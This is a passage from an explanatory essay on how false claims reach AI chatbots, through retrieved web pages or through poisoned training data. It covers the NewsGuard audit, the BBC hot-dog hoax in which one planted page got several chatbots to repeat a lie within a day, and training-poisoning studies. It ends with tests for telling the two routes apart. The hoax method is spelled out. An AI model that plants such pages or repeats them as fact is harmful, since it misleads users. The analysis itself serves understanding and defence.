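Publicity can also close a data void. An article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT and Copilot were given two of NewsGuard's prompts in late 2025. Both chatbots identified the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. The article describes the test as anecdotal. By then the dispute had also given people reasons to write about the claims, so the test doesn't show how the chatbots would have answered before NewsGuard's audit.

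#### Retrieved pages or training data?

Much of the coverage treated the dispute as one about training data. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" wrote that propaganda could corrupt the models themselves. As evidence, they noted that other organisations had found chatbots citing the network. But a chatbot that links to an article has most likely just retrieved it.

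NewsGuard itself more carefully described the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quoted that phrase under a headline about training data. The network's pages may well be in some training corpora, but neither study tested whether they had changed any model's weights.

### The hot-dog test

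A joke from early 2026 illustrates the difference between retrieval and training. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes how he got chatbots to repeat a lie about himself. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers above Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating the claims on Germain's page, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes said the page might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it wasn't satire. For a while afterwards, they seemed to treat it more seriously.

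Schneier (2026) reprinted part of the story as *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but that title is almost certainly wrong. Developers take weeks or months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a page published yesterday can't have changed the weights of a chatbot people are using today. The chatbots must have found the page through search, which also explains why an edit to the page could change their answers so quickly.

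The subject was an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that hardly anyone had searched for it before, which made it easy to dominate. By contrast, a page claiming that Germain had won the men's 100 metres at the Olympics would have competed with thousands of reliable results.

Media coverage of the hoax soon filled the void. When a commenter on Schneier's post asked Grok about the hot-dog ranking a few weeks later, it answered that the page was a deliberate hoax and described the coverage. A future model trained on all this text will probably learn about the hoax rather than the championship. An attacker who didn't publicize the hoax would avoid this problem.

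#### The cheaper route

Gwern's advice to writers is mostly about training data, but he has also argued that training may be an inefficient way to influence a model. It requires publishing many texts and hoping that a developer collects them and that the model retains their content. When a model retrieves web pages, one page that ranks well in search can be enough. His example is Sydney, the search-connected chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, which showed how quickly web text could affect a model that read it.

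The comparison with the pretraining experiments supports him. Alber and colleagues needed 2,000 articles to produce a modest increase in harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues used the equivalent of about a million tokens per comparison. Germain used one page and got results the next day.

Retrieval has disadvantages for an attacker too. The planted page must keep ranking well, its owner must keep it online, and users can often see the link. A search engine can remove the page in a day. If a false belief is in the weights, the developer may have to retrain the model, and the model can repeat the belief even without web access.

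### How to tell retrieval from training

The simplest way to test whether a finished chatbot learned a claim in training is to turn off web search and ask again. If the hot-dog claim disappears, it came from retrieval; if it remains and is too specific to be a lucky guess, the model has probably learned it. Asking who eats the most hot dogs is a poor test because a model might name any journalist, but it is very unlikely to invent the same South Dakota championship by chance.

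Dates provide a second check, because a model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its training data ends. An earlier date doesn't prove that an answer came from training, since a chatbot can also retrieve a page that was in its training data.

The owner of a page can also change one invented detail, such as the number of hot dogs, and ask the question again after the search engine has updated its copy. If the answer has the new number, it must have come from retrieval. An answer with the old number is harder to interpret, because the search engine or another website may still have the earlier version.

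Citations are less reliable than any of these tests. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers, so a link doesn't prove that an answer came from the linked page.

People outside the company may also be unable to turn off every kind of retrieval, or even to tell when it happens. Testers can rule out retrieval by running an open model on their own computer with no internet connection. With a commercial chatbot, only the developer can be certain which pages the model was given.

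Even then, the two routes can interact, because what a model learned in training affects how it uses a retrieved page, including whether it recognises a joke. Claude might have answered as it did in the hot-dog test because it was better at judging the page, or because its search tool never found it. To find out which, a tester would have to give each model the same page directly and compare the answers.
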